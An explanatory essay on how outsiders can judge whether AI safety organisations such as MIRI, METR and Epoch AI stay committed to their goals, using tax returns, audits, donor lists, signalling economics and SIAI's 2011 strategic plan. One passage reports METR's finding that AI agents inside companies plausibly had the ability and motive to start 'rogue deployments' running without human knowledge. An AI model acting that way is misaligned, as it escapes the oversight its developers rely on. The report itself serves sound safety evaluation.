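# Checking an AI safety organisation's commitment to its goal from outside, and what its published plans and accounts can show

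## What an outsider is trying to check, and why it is hard

A safety organisation is a nonprofit or company whose stated purpose is, wholly or in large part, to reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small research nonprofit in California, is one of the oldest. It was founded in 2000 and was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) until 2013. OpenAI and Anthropic, which build some of the most capable AI systems, also count safety among their reasons for existing. Such organisations ask donors for money and researchers for years of their working lives. Most of these people have only the public record from which to judge whether the organisation will still serve its stated goal when doing so becomes inconvenient. The public record is everything an outsider can obtain without the organisation's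 special permission, including publications, tax filings, archived web pages, court papers and press reports.

Reinhart (2011) describes one such attempt in *SIAI—An Examination*. He had no tie to SIAI and had never given it money. He downloaded its Form 990s for 2002 to 2009, the annual returns that most US tax-exempt organisations must file and make public, and copied the figures into a spreadsheet. He had expected an organisation that lost money and lived on many small gifts, but he found a surplus in all but one year and a heavy reliance on a few large donors. The exercise persuaded him to give, though he still asked how donors would verify the value of SIAI's core research in the years ahead, and he conceded that "tax documents can only tell us so much". He could judge from the returns whether the managers handled money with care, but not what they would do if a large donor wanted something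 other than safety.

### Commitment, competence and effect

People who ask whether an organisation "really works on AI safety" may be asking about its commitment, its competence or its effect. It is committed if it puts the goal first when the goal conflicts with money, growth or reputation. It is competent if its staff can do the work the goal requires. It has had the intended effect if the risk is lower than it would have been without the organisation.

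An organisation can have commitment, competence or a good effect without the other two. The members of a research group may be committed enough to turn down better-paid jobs and refuse every contract that would distract them, but achieve nothing because they lack the mathematics for the problem they have chosen. A strong engineering team has only competence if it has the skills that safety research needs but uses them on whatever product sells best that year. An institute can have a good effect without commitment or competence. For example, someone might found one for the publicity, hire nobody who can do research, and hold a conference where two strangers meet and later start a project that makes AI systems safer. A donor would be unwise to trust that institute, even though the world is better off for it.

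A conversation from May 2011 shows how quickly these claims mix in practice. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, put his doubts about SIAI to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who thought well of it. In the edited transcript (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Karnofsky admits that he is "struggling for a way to evaluate the SIAI team". He liked some of its writing but saw few of the technical credentials or accomplishments he would expect. Tallinn answered, as a lifelong programmer, that the staff were very intelligent and immersed in the right problems. That exchange is mostly about competence. Dario Amodei, who was also on the call and co-founded Anthropic a decade later, worried instead that SIAI's whole vocabulary of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI was too vague to apply to whatever actually happened. That worry is about effect, since a team of any ability could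 fail for this reason. Neither doubt is about the staff's sincerity, and Tallinn's good opinion of their intelligence does little to establish it.

Commitment is worth checking separately because it affects how an organisation responds to events that nobody foresaw. Outsiders who fund a group for ten years depend on that response. A committed organisation that finds its method failing will look for another, while an uncommitted one may keep the method if donors like it, or quietly change the goal.

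### Why success and failure are hard to see

A charity that drills wells can count how many still work after a year. SIAI could not measure its results that way in 2011, because it was preparing for a kind of machine that nobody had built. Tallinn granted that the exact value of safety tools was hard to assess, since nobody knew how long it would be before anyone might need them. To Karnofsky, the work seemed a bit like trying to design Facebook before the internet was in use. That gap is narrower now, and researchers can try many safety methods on working systems. But they can't confirm that a method that works on those systems will also work on far more capable ones until someone builds them.

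Even the arrival of such systems may not settle the matter. Suppose, with invented figures, that an organisation's work cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 20% to 18%. That would be a very large achievement, but we would observe only one outcome. A good outcome would have an 82% chance with the organisation and an 80% chance without it, so seeing one would be almost no evidence that the work mattered. A bad outcome would not prove the work worthless either, and it might leave no one alive to review it. Sound work can also become irrelevant before it is used. Karnofsky thought there was a good chance that new tools for understanding intelligence would make SIAI's results moot before they were useful.

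Tallinn replied that he put the probability of dying in an AI disaster in double digits, and that a person with a terminal disease does not wait for ideal conditions before looking for a cure. This is a good reason to fund somebody, but a much weaker reason to fund one group over another, because it applies equally to every group with a plausible story. Tallinn knew of between two and five safety-conscious research groups at the time, so he hardly had to choose, but his argument helps a donor less as the number of groups grows.

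An outsider cannot check an AI safety organisation's work by asking the people it is meant to benefit. A donor who doubts a famine charity can pay someone to ask the villagers whether food arrived. AI safety work is meant to benefit everyone, including people not yet born, by preventing something from happening, and nobody alive can tell from experience whether it has done so.

Conduct is also hard to interpret because many different activities fit the same goal. By 2011 SIAI had founded the discussion site Less Wrong, published papers on machine ethics and run an annual conference, a visiting fellows programme and a training camp in rational thinking. Reinhart counted the conference as work against existential risk because it made the subject respectable and brought useful people together. That may be right, but the same reasoning would cover almost any event attended by well-regarded and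 useful people. Karnofsky urged SIAI to produce commercially viable innovations along the way, for instance in speech recognition or translation, so that the market would test its insight. Tallinn thought this no more necessary than it is for a cure to have uses outside medicine. If SIAI had followed the advice, critics could have called it a turn towards money, while supporters called it proof of skill. An outsider who accepts any activity as serving the goal cannot use activities to judge the organisation's commitment to it.

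Finally, the organisation chooses most of what outsiders see. Its staff write the annual review and decide which projects to leave out. They may omit a project because it failed, because its researchers lost interest, or because it never started. An AI safety organisation may also withhold a result because it could help someone build a dangerous system, a reason most charities can't give. MIRI has kept some of its research unpublished by policy for reasons of this kind. Such secrecy may be well justified, but an organisation that isn't committed to its goal could give the same explanation.

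### What economists and lawyers make of the problem

Economists call this kind of situation a principal-agent problem. A principal (here, the donor) relies on an agent (the organisation) whose interests may differ from the principal's and whose actions or motives the principal cannot fully observe. The usual remedies are to pay the agent by results or to monitor its work. In AI safety, the results may come too late to base payment on, and monitoring helps only if the donor understands the work. The remaining option is to choose an organisation that already shares the donor's goal, which is why the organisation's commitment matters so much.

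A narrower idea, the credence good, describes the donor's position more closely. Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge them. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, say that a buyer can judge clothes by inspecting them before purchase and wine by drinking it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot fully judge even afterwards. Car repair and medical treatment are the standard cases. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, a later article, gives the example of a mechanic who replaces brake shoes too early. The new ones work just as well as they would if the old ones had been faulty. Conversely, a toothache does not show that the dentist neglected the tooth at the last check-up.

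Karni returned to the subject decades later in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020), which names two sources of the problem. The customer lacks the expertise to assess what he needs, and the seller who diagnoses the fault also sells the repair, because doing both together is cheaper. A safety organisation fits this description well. Its researchers tell the public how large the danger is and what kind of work would reduce it, and then ask for money to do that work. This is not improper in itself, since the people who know most about a neglected danger will often be the ones working on it. But in other fields the same arrangement tempts experts to sell customers more than they need. Chiu and Karni cite a finding that the general population of the Swiss canton of Ticino had a third more operations than doctors and their relatives did, and a field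 experiment in Athens in which taxi drivers took passengers who did not know the best route on longer detours.

Competition does not reliably prevent this. In Chiu and Karni's model, no equilibrium is free of fraud. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) reaches a more favourable result, but only under certain conditions. One is that the customer can either verify which treatment the expert performed or hold the expert liable if the problem persists. The paper notes that every earlier model in the literature assumed at least one of the two. A motorist can verify a repair by asking to see the old part, and can hold the mechanic liable by refusing to pay until the car runs. A donor to a safety organisation cannot withhold payment in this way, because nobody can tell when the problem has been fixed. The donor is left with verification, which requires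 records that let an outsider confirm the organisation did the work it described. Such records guard against charging for work never done, but they do not show that the work was worth doing.

In these models, the mechanic knows what is wrong with the car, but a safety researcher often does not know which work will turn out to matter. A poor choice of project may therefore be an honest mistake. Second opinions are also less useful when experts disagree in good faith about which work matters.

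The legal scholar Henry Hansmann proposed in 1980 that nonprofits exist largely to address this sort of difficulty. A nonprofit may earn a surplus but may not distribute it to the people who control it. When buyers or donors cannot judge what they are getting, which Hansmann called contract failure, this rule gives managers less reason to cheat because they cannot pocket the savings as profit. *Assessing the "Contract Failure" Explanation for Nonprofit Organizations and Their Tax-Exempt Status*, a law review article, gives the example of a donor who pays for famine relief abroad and might not trust a for-profit company to deliver it.

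Lawyers have argued about the theory ever since. *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, a reply in the *Michigan Law Review*, accepts contract failure as an account of donors but rejects it for paying customers. On that view, Hansmann's reasoning still applies to a donor-funded group such as MIRI but gives little reassurance to the customers of an AI company. Hwang and Lund (2025) discuss the theory's limits in part of a *Columbia Law Review* article. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) concludes that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy than firms. Whichever view is right, the ban on distributing profit removes one temptation, but a nonprofit's managers can still pursue salary, prestige, interesting work or size at the expense of the goal. The legal form is therefore at best a mild sign of commitment, and it is not evidence of competence.

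### Which evidence should change an outsider's mind

An organisation's form proves little, and its statements may seem to prove even less. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for a statement that carries no penalty for the speaker if it is false. A sentence on a website about benefiting humanity is the clearest example, since anyone can write one. A "costly signal", by contrast, is an act that an uncommitted organisation would lose too much by imitating.

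The idea goes back to *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973). An employer cannot observe how productive an applicant will be, and applicants have every reason to praise themselves. Spence showed that employers can use schooling to identify abler applicants even if it teaches nothing useful, provided that abler people need less money, time or effort to complete it. In his example, a less able worker is worth 1 to the employer and an abler one is worth 2. An amount *y* of schooling costs the less able worker *y* and the abler one *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** of schooling and 1 to everybody else. The less able worker would end up with 2 − *y\** if he got the schooling and 1 if he didn't, so he skips it if *y\** is above 1. The abler worker would end up with 2 − *y\**/2 if he got it, which is more than 1 as long as *y\** is below 2. If *y\** is between 1 and 2, only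 the abler workers get the schooling, which confirms the employer's belief that it indicates ability. If *y\** is 0.5, both kinds of worker get it, so the employer cannot use it to tell them apart.

An expensive act is evidence of commitment only if it is a greater sacrifice for an uncommitted organisation than for a committed one. A handsome annual report costs both the same to print. Delaying a profitable product is better evidence, because it hurts most where profit was the aim. Low pay lies somewhere between. Reinhart remarked that Eliezer Yudkowsky, SIAI's best-known researcher, could have earned a fair amount more as a software developer in private industry. Someone who cares about the goal gives up less overall by accepting the lower salary, because he also values the work itself. The same is true of someone who enjoys the attention. Spence noted that a signal may distinguish people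 on one quality and not on another. Modest salaries separate people who want money from people who want something else, but they don't separate those who care about the goal from those who enjoy the attention.

Some false claims are riskier to make than others. Spence limited his model to people who rarely enter the market, because those who return often have a reputation for accuracy to protect. An organisation that returns to the same donors every year has such a reputation too, so it risks something by publishing a false claim if anyone can catch it. If it promises to finish a named project by December and doesn't, it faces embarrassment in January, but a claim to have reduced the risk from AI may not expose it to any embarrassment for decades.

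Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns these points into arithmetic. Write *C* for "the organisation is committed" and *E* for a piece of evidence:

P(*C* given *E*) = P(*E* given *C*) × P(*C*) ÷ [P(*E* given *C*) × P(*C*) + P(*E* given not *C*) × P(not *C*)]

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 60% chance that an organisation is committed to its goal. The organisation files a tax return, as the law requires of everyone. Committed and uncommitted organisations are equally likely to file one, so the outsider's estimate stays at 60%. The organisation then publishes a candid report listing the goals it set and failed to meet. If 40% of committed organisations and 10% of uncommitted ones would publish such a report, the estimate rises to (0.4 × 0.6) ÷ (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4) = 0.24 ÷ 0.28, or about 86%. All these inputs are invented, as are those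 in the other rows of the table.

| What the outsider sees, starting from 60% | Chance if committed | Chance if uncommitted | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A legally required filing | equal | equal | 60% |
| A candid report of failed goals | 40% | 10% | 86% |
| No such report | 60% | 90% | 50% |
| A candid report, after others have learned to copy the style | 40% | 30% | 67% |

Even a well-written document is not evidence of commitment if an uncommitted organisation would have published much the same thing. Every nonprofit above a certain size files a return, so the filing itself is not evidence, but the salaries and spending reported in it can be, because they can differ between committed and uncommitted organisations.

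On these figures, a missing report lowers the estimate from 60% to 50%. This is a smaller change than the rise to 86% when a report is published, because most committed organisations would not have published one either. The last row shows how this evidence weakens once donors are known to reward candour. Organisations that care only about donations will then learn to admit small failures in a pleasant tone, so the same text will be much weaker evidence of commitment.

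A second candid report from the same organisation does not multiply the odds by four again, since a group with a habit of candour, whatever its motive, will probably repeat it. The calculation also concerns only commitment. A list of missed goals may be good evidence that an organisation is honest about its purpose, but because it did miss those goals, a reader who becomes surer of its commitment may also have to think less of its competence.

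## What safety organisations publish about themselves

The law requires some of a safety organisation's documents, and the organisation chooses to write the rest. A strategic plan is a published statement of an organisation's goals for a period and the actions meant to reach them. Because the organisation could have chosen not to publish one, the plan's existence can be weak evidence of commitment, unlike that of a compulsory tax return. But usually nobody outside the organisation has checked the plan. The table compares the main documents on these points.

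| Document | Does a law require it? | Who checks it from outside | How late it appears | What it can and cannot show about priorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual tax return (Form 990) | Yes, for most US tax-exempt organisations | Nobody beforehand; the tax authority may examine it later | Up to 10½ months after the year ends | Broad categories of spending and the top salaries; not the reasons for them |
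| Application for tax exemption | Yes, once | The tax authority, before it grants the exemption | On request from then on | What the founders said they would do; not what their successors do |
| Audited or reviewed accounts | In some US states, above a certain size | An independent accountant | Nine months in California, if the law requires an audit | Whether the figures are reliable; not whether the spending served the goal |
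| Trustees' annual report and accounts (England and Wales) | Yes, for registered charities | An examiner or auditor checks the accounts, above a certain income | Ten months | The trustees' view of the year's work; not the failures they left out |
| Strategic plan | Not in the US | Usually nobody | When the organisation chooses | Which goals came first when staff wrote it; not whether that order would survive a conflict with money |
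| Annual review | Not in the US | Usually nobody | When the organisation chooses | What staff finished and will discuss; not what they quietly dropped |
| Donor list | No, except for private foundations | Usually nobody | When the organisation chooses | Whose money the organisation relies on; not what donors asked for in return |
| Policies on conflicts of interest and whistleblowing | No general duty to publish them | Usually nobody | When the organisation chooses | What staff should do when interests clash; not what they did |
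| Funder's grant database | Private foundations must list grants in their returns; other funders choose | Usually nobody but the funder | Varies by funder | What the funder thought it was paying for; not how the grantee used the money |
| AI company's safety framework | In California, for the largest developers | Reviewers whom the company invites | Varies by company | Promises specific enough to break; not whether the company will keep them |
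| AI company's risk report | Partly, in California | Reviewers whom the company invites | Varies by company | What the company says it knew about a danger; not how much that affected its decisions |
| Public benefit statement | Yes, in Delaware, but only to stockholders | Nobody, unless the company's own rules provide for it | Every two years, and perhaps never in public | The board's objectives and results; nothing at all to an outsider who cannot get a copy |

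Most outside checks concern money. An accountant may test whether a researcher's salary is recorded correctly, but not whether the research was a better use of the money than a conference. The plans and reviews do discuss such choices, but the organisation's own staff write them.

### What US law makes public

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, sets the minimum that American nonprofits must disclose. Under its *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organization returns and applications*, a tax-exempt organisation must let anyone inspect its annual return, with all schedules and attachments, for three years from the due date or the filing date, whichever is later. An organisation that posts its return online doesn't have to send out copies, but it must still show the return to visitors. It may leave out all contributors' names and addresses unless it is a private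 foundation, a charity usually funded by one family or company. A donor list on a nonprofit's website is therefore voluntary, and the organisation decides whom to include.

Anyone can also ask for the application for tax exemption, its supporting papers and the IRS's reply. The IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns* explains that they can do this at the principal office during business hours or in writing, and that the organisation may charge a reasonable fee for copying and postage. The application is useful because it records the plans the founders stated before they had much money or reputation to protect. Officers sign both the application and the return under penalty of perjury, which makes these documents more reliable about facts than a website. However, an organisation can later change its purpose without committing perjury.

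Three years of returns cover little of the history of an organisation that began in 2000. Free databases fill much of the gap. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, runs one whose page *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* goes back to 2001. A small organisation, with revenue below $200,000 and assets below $500,000, may file a shorter form, and one that takes in less than $50,000 only has to send the IRS an electronic postcard confirming that it still exists. That postcard may be the only financial record a donor can find of a new safety group's first year.

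The returns are also slow to appear. The IRS's *Annual exempt organization return* gives the deadline as the 15th day of the fifth month after the accounting year ends, which is 15 May for an organisation that uses calendar years. The organisation can get an automatic six-month extension. A payment made in January 2025 may therefore stay out of public view until November 2026.

### Audits in California and charity accounts in England and Wales

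State law largely decides whether an American nonprofit must have its accounts audited. The National Council of Nonprofits' guide to state rules lists no audit requirement for Arizona and a threshold of $2 million in annual revenue for California, where MIRI works. The California Registry of Charitable Trusts' *Audit Requirements under the Nonprofit Integrity Act* adds that a charity above the threshold must let the public inspect its audited accounts within nine months of the end of the year. Its board must appoint an audit committee that excludes staff, the chief executive and the treasurer. Government grants do not count towards the $2 million if the charity has to account for them to the agency that paid. Adler & Colvin's *California's Nonprofit Integrity Act of 2004*, a law firm's guide, explains that the state's Attorney General interprets "gross revenues" in the law as total revenue,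 so an outsider can usually apply the test with a single figure from the tax return.

An audit is stricter than a review, the other common check. An auditor tests the records behind the accounts, for instance by tracing payments to invoices. In a review, the accountant mainly asks managers questions and compares figures with one another, so they could miss a false invoice for a plausible amount.

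England and Wales also have a lighter check than an audit, the independent examination. The Charity Commission, the regulator, explains in *Independent Examination of Charity Accounts* (2017) that an auditor gathers enough evidence to state whether the accounts give a "true and fair view", while an examiner does less work and reports on a limited set of matters.

*Changes to charity accounting and reporting* says that the income threshold for a full charity audit rises from £1 million to £1.5 million for financial years ending on or after 30 September 2026. Large assets can also trigger an audit. *New financial thresholds effective 30 September 2026*, a notice from the accountants' institute ICAEW, puts the new asset limit at £5 million for charities with an income above £500,000. It also reports a government estimate that about 2,000 charities will no longer need an audit. For example, a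 safety charity with an income of £1.2 million and few assets needed an audit for 2025 but will need only an examination for 2026. An outsider who doesn't know that the law has changed might see the missing audit and suspect the trustees of hiding something.

British charities also have to describe their work. According to the government guidance *Prepare a trustees' annual report for your charity*, the trustees must state the charity's purposes, its main activities and achievements during the year, what it holds in reserve and why, and who has the right to appoint trustees. Charities have ten months from the end of their financial year to file, as *Prepare a charity annual return* explains, and the Charity Commission's register includes the reports and accounts it receives. For charities that prepare full accruals accounts, the rules for 2026 also include a section on plans for future periods.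 An English charity therefore has to report on its work even after a bad year, when an American nonprofit could skip its annual review. The trustees can still choose which achievements to mention.

### MIRI's transparency page

MIRI puts most of its disclosures on a single web page, *Transparency and Financials*, which makes it easy to compare copies from different dates. In November 2024, the page contained a statement of goals, seven policies, a list of the largest donors, tax returns for 2000 to 2022, and accountants' reports for 2012 to 2023. By August 2026, MIRI had changed the page in several places.

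In its 2024 statement of goals, MIRI said that it exists to ensure that smarter-than-human AI has a positive impact, and then called for work towards "a theory of extraordinarily reliable and robust AI agent designs". An outsider can check the second part much more easily, because it names a kind of research. But it no longer described MIRI's main plan, since MIRI had announced in January 2024 that it would put policy work and public communication ahead of technical research. The sentence about agent designs was still on the page ten months later and had gone by August 2026. Because MIRI had announced the change openly, neglect is a better explanation for the delay than deceit. Even so, a donor who relied on the page in late 2024 could have given money for a research programme that was no longer the priority. The sentence that remains would fit almost any strategy, so an outsider has to look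 for dated announcements to find out which one MIRI is following.

The seven policy entries in the 2024 copy covered the environment, pay, conflicts of interest, whistleblowing, equal employment and harassment, the keeping and destruction of documents, and privacy. The entries on conflicts of interest and whistleblowing matter most for judging commitment. A conflict of interest policy sets rules for directors who stand to gain from a decision, and a whistleblower policy is meant to protect employees who report wrongdoing. But any nonprofit can adopt standard wording for both, and the page does not record whether anyone at MIRI has ever used them. In the August 2026 copy, the headings for policies and tax returns have no items under them. Saved copies of web pages often lose links, so the items were more likely lost in copying than withdrawn by MIRI.

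MIRI's list of major donors grew from ten names in the 2024 copy to twelve in the 2026 copy. It covers everyone who has given at least $500,000, and a separate page names donors of $5,000 or more who wanted acknowledgement. Two of the ten donors in 2024 were anonymous investors in the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The 2026 list adds a third, who gave that year, and Richard Schwall, the founder of a group called Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens. MIRI does not give individual amounts, but it may rank donors by the total they have given. The new anonymous donor appears fourth, and Jaan Tallinn has moved from seventh to fifth. If the ranking is by total, the newcomer's gift was larger than everything the Thiel Foundation has given since MIRI began. MIRI does not explain the order on the page, so this is only a guess to test against other records.

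MIRI had posted 23 years of returns by November 2024, though the law required only three. Posting them took MIRI little effort, but it saves outsiders much work and lets them compare the organisation across several changes of leadership. The audits are more up to date than the returns. By August 2026, MIRI had posted its audit for 2025, while the latest return in ProPublica's database was for 2024.

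The reports also changed from reviews for 2012 to 2015 to audits, which are stricter, from 2016 onwards. California's $2 million revenue threshold for requiring an audit is a simpler explanation for this change than growing openness. According to ProPublica, MIRI's revenue rose from $1.66 million in 2015 to $2.36 million in 2016, the first year audited. Revenue later fell below the threshold, to $1.91 million in 2022, $1.86 million in 2023 and $1.53 million in 2024, but MIRI kept commissioning audits.

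The California rule did not require the audits for those three years, so they are better evidence of commitment than the earlier ones, but still not strong evidence. MIRI's managers may have wanted to keep a good habit, a large funder may have insisted, or the managers may have expected revenue to recover. An organisation that cared mainly about donations would have had the same reasons.

### What METR and Epoch AI disclose

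METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a safety nonprofit that studies advanced AI agents to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Its "About" page names many donors and links to a conflict of interest policy. The page doesn't include tax returns, accounts or a whistleblower policy, though these may exist elsewhere. Nonprofits that file Form 990 must state on it whether they have a written whistleblower policy, and ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* has METR's return for 2024. The return shows revenue of $13.6 million, 99.7% of it from contributions. METR works from Berkeley, and a Californian charity of that size would normally need an audit that the public can inspect.

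METR's page is more informative than MIRI's about money from AI companies. METR has assessed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so a reader may worry that it depends on the companies it judges. It states that it has accepted no funding from AI companies, but that some have given it access to their models and substantial free use of them. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable systems. This rule seems to have become stricter, because METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, had said in a set of forum posts, *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, that METR was open to gifts from individual employees if they were not senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of its funding.

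Turning away such donors is closer to a costly signal than anything on MIRI's page, because many employees of these companies are rich and interested in safety. An organisation that mainly wanted to grow would find the rule harder to accept than METR does. But METR gives up less when other donors offer plenty, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, more than five times its revenue for all of 2024. The first tax return covering that period is not due until May 2027, or November with an extension.

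Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that studies trends in AI, gives more detail about its donors than MIRI or METR do. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more, with dates and exact amounts.

| Organisation | Who appears on the donor list | Amounts | Dates | Purposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Everyone who has given at least $500,000, some of them anonymously | Only the minimum | Only for anonymous donors | None |
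| METR | A selection of supporters | None | None | None |
| Epoch AI | Donors of $70,000 or more | Exact | Month and year | General support or a named project |

An outsider can use Epoch AI's donor list to calculate how much Epoch AI relies on one funder. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy when it made its earlier grants to MIRI, gave Epoch AI about $26.1 million between March and October 2026. Most of this was one $22.7 million grant for general support, and smaller grants paid for computing and a public tracker of data centres. Readers cannot make the same calculation from METR's or MIRI's donor lists.

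Funders' records can sometimes supply the missing amounts. Coefficient Giving has long published a database of its grants, but MIRI's page still uses the funder's old name, Open Philanthropy, so a search for its support of MIRI may need both names. MIRI describes the Thiel Foundation as a private foundation, and private foundations must list the grants they make in their public tax returns. There is no comparable public record of gifts that individuals make directly.

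### What AI companies disclose

Anthropic and the main operating company of OpenAI are both Delaware public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose charters also name a public benefit. Neither files a Form 990, although the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation does. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires such a company to send its stockholders a statement at least once every two years. The statement must give the board's objectives for promoting the benefit, its standards for measuring progress, factual information about the results, and an assessment of how well the company has done.

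This statement comes closer than any other legally required document to telling outsiders what they want to know, but the law gives the public no right to see it. A company's charter or bylaws may require it to publish the statement, issue it more often, or have a third party certify the company's progress. The law firm Akin Gump's guide *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* notes that other states typically require public annual reports.

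Only stockholders, not members of the public, can sue a company for striking the wrong balance between profit and the public benefit. Those who sue must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million if that is less. In an unlisted company worth $500 billion, 2% would be worth $10 billion.

Outsiders have to rely mostly on safety frameworks and risk reports. In a safety framework, a company says which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what safeguards it will add if a model has them. METR prototyped this approach, and many developers have since adopted policies based on it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

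A risk report describes the dangers a company sees in its own systems, and some companies let outsiders review parts of it. METR reviewed the section on automated research and development in Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026. In a notice reposted by AI Today, METR says it wrote one review of the version it first received and another that anticipated changes to the public version. Readers can compare the two reviews to see which of METR's criticisms applied only to the earlier text.

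METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a broader check. Between March and June, METR published its own risk report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to nonpublic information about how the companies used them. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. An outsider could not have learned this from the companies' public documents, but METR needed the companies' permission, and any of them could refuse next time. The risk report assesses how dangerous the systems are, but not what managers would give up to make them safer. It will provide evidence about their commitment only when the companies respond, for example by delaying a profitable use of the agents or by carrying on as before.

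## Testing a mission statement and a strategic plan

An outsider needs nobody's permission to compare what an organisation planned with what it did next. The comparison takes an afternoon and has five steps:

1. Copy out every goal in the organisation's own words, from a dated copy of the plan.
2. Mark whether each goal names a result, a date and a measure. "Publish a whistleblower policy by June" passes, because in June the policy is either on the website or not. "Raise awareness" fails on all three.
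3. Find the organisation's own later account of each goal.
4. Score each goal as met, partly met or not met, including any that the organisation has stopped mentioning.
5. Sort the scores by kind of goal, such as research, fundraising and office administration.

It is best to mark the goals before reading the later account, because the organisation will naturally dwell on what went well. It also helps to sort the scores by type of goal, because an organisation with one research goal and nine office tasks can meet 90% of its goals without doing any research.

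### The Singularity Institute's plan of 2011

The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) suits this exercise because the organisation later scored it in public. Luke Muehlhauser joined as an intern in April 2011 and helped write the plan. By the summer of 2012 he was executive director, and he went through the goals one by one on Less Wrong. He also said the plan had taken over 100 hours. That was a lot of work for a small staff, but an uncommitted organisation could have put in the same hours.

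SIAI's stated mission was to ensure that "the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society". Its three strategies were to solve research problems (chiefly in the theory of "Friendly AI", its name for a self-improving AI with humane values), to mobilise people and money, and to improve the organisation itself. Under these strategies it listed 20 numbered goals, many with subgoals.

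None of the 20 goals had a date, though SIAI named some broad priorities for 2011–2012. Muehlhauser wrote in 2012 that he had hoped to finish most of the list by the end of that year, and had known that it held more than SIAI could manage. A donor reading the plan in 2011 could not have known either. The only numerical target among the goals and subgoals was a board with five independent members, and Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell complained that the plan lacked clear metrics.

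The table gives a strict reading of Muehlhauser's answers. Another reader might move a goal or two.

| Strategy | Goals | Met | Partly met or under way | Not done or postponed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve research problems | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Mobilise people and money | 9 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Improve the organisation | 7 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

Muehlhauser sometimes rated SIAI's progress more generously than the table does. He wrote "Done" beside the goal of improving SIAI's web presence, but explained that SIAI had skipped two of the goal's five subgoals, articles for other sites and explanatory videos, because they were not worth the money. The table counts that goal as partly met. For some of the successes, the only evidence is his own account. He estimated that volunteers were doing two to five times as much work per month as in the past few years, and he described the work of building relationships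 with other communities as mostly invisible.

SIAI did the least on the research goals closest to its mission. It had recruited half a dozen research associates and nearly a dozen remote researchers. But Muehlhauser said he had never planned to be solving the open problems of Friendly AI by the end of 2012, and called this a long-term goal. On estimating the current level of AI risk, he wrote, "Alas, we haven't done much of this", and said he would have liked the cash to hire someone for it.

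Nobody could reasonably expect a small group to solve such problems in a year, but SIAI had not marked the goal as long-term in the plan. Muehlhauser sorted the goals into short-term and long-term only when he scored them, and he put applying for grants and publishing audited accounts in the long-term group too. In an April 2013 post on its new strategy, MIRI (2013) reported that the short-term goals of 2011 "were largely accomplished". That may be fair, but an organisation can make almost any plan look largely successful if it decides afterwards which goals were short-term.

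One research goal was easier to check. SIAI wanted to clarify the open problems in its field, which it could do by publishing a list. Muehlhauser counted an existing essay as partial progress and told readers to expect a series of posts by Eliezer Yudkowsky from late August 2012. In late September a reader asked whether the series was still coming. The following April, MIRI again announced that Yudkowsky would describe several open problems, and said he was drafting the first. In October 2013 Karnofsky and two researchers, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, met MIRI's leaders. In Open Philanthropy's transcript of the meeting, *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Yudkowsky still said his next action was to describe "a bunch of open problems". He may have written up some of them in the meantime. Even so, an outsider who had noted the August date would have seen a delay that MIRI left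 out of its summary.

### When the checkable goals are administrative

SIAI took nine of its subgoals from the guidelines of Charity Navigator, an American organisation that rates charities. By the summer of 2012, SIAI had met six. It had put its tax returns on a transparency page, listed its board members, and published policies on conflicts of interest, whistleblowing, officers' pay and privacy. It had dropped the goal of having five independent board members. Audited accounts and a record-keeping policy were still pending.

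To meet those six goals, SIAI only had to put text or existing documents on its website. Two of the other three would have let someone else check the managers, since independent directors could have overruled them and an auditor would have tested their books. Muehlhauser openly gave plausible reasons for not meeting either goal. He thought a small board ran more efficiently, having heard "nightmare stories" about large ones, and SIAI needed a bookkeeper to clean up its records before an accountant could audit them. But a small board is also more comfortable for the executive who answers to it, so his explanation doesn't settle why SIAI dropped the board goal. MIRI later completed the two pending items.

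A score of six out of nine is therefore good evidence that SIAI's staff followed through on simple tasks. It is no evidence that they could do the research, and only weak evidence that they would put safety before money, because these policies also helped with fundraising. In *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011), a discussion thread about the new plan, one donor wrote that they had given $500 in January and had not been considering another gift. They then gave another $500, citing especially the "action points for increasing transparency and efficiency". If other donors respond the same way, an organisation will learn to fill its plans with tasks that it can finish and donors can check.

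Administrative goals still matter, though. Muehlhauser wrote that SIAI was "in pretty bad shape" when he arrived, and an organisation without reliable accounts cannot show that research money went to research. He also found that donors in general were unexcited by such reforms and wanted SIAI to move from building a movement to research. If he was right, he spent time on reforms that lost SIAI some support, which is better evidence of good motives than the policies themselves.

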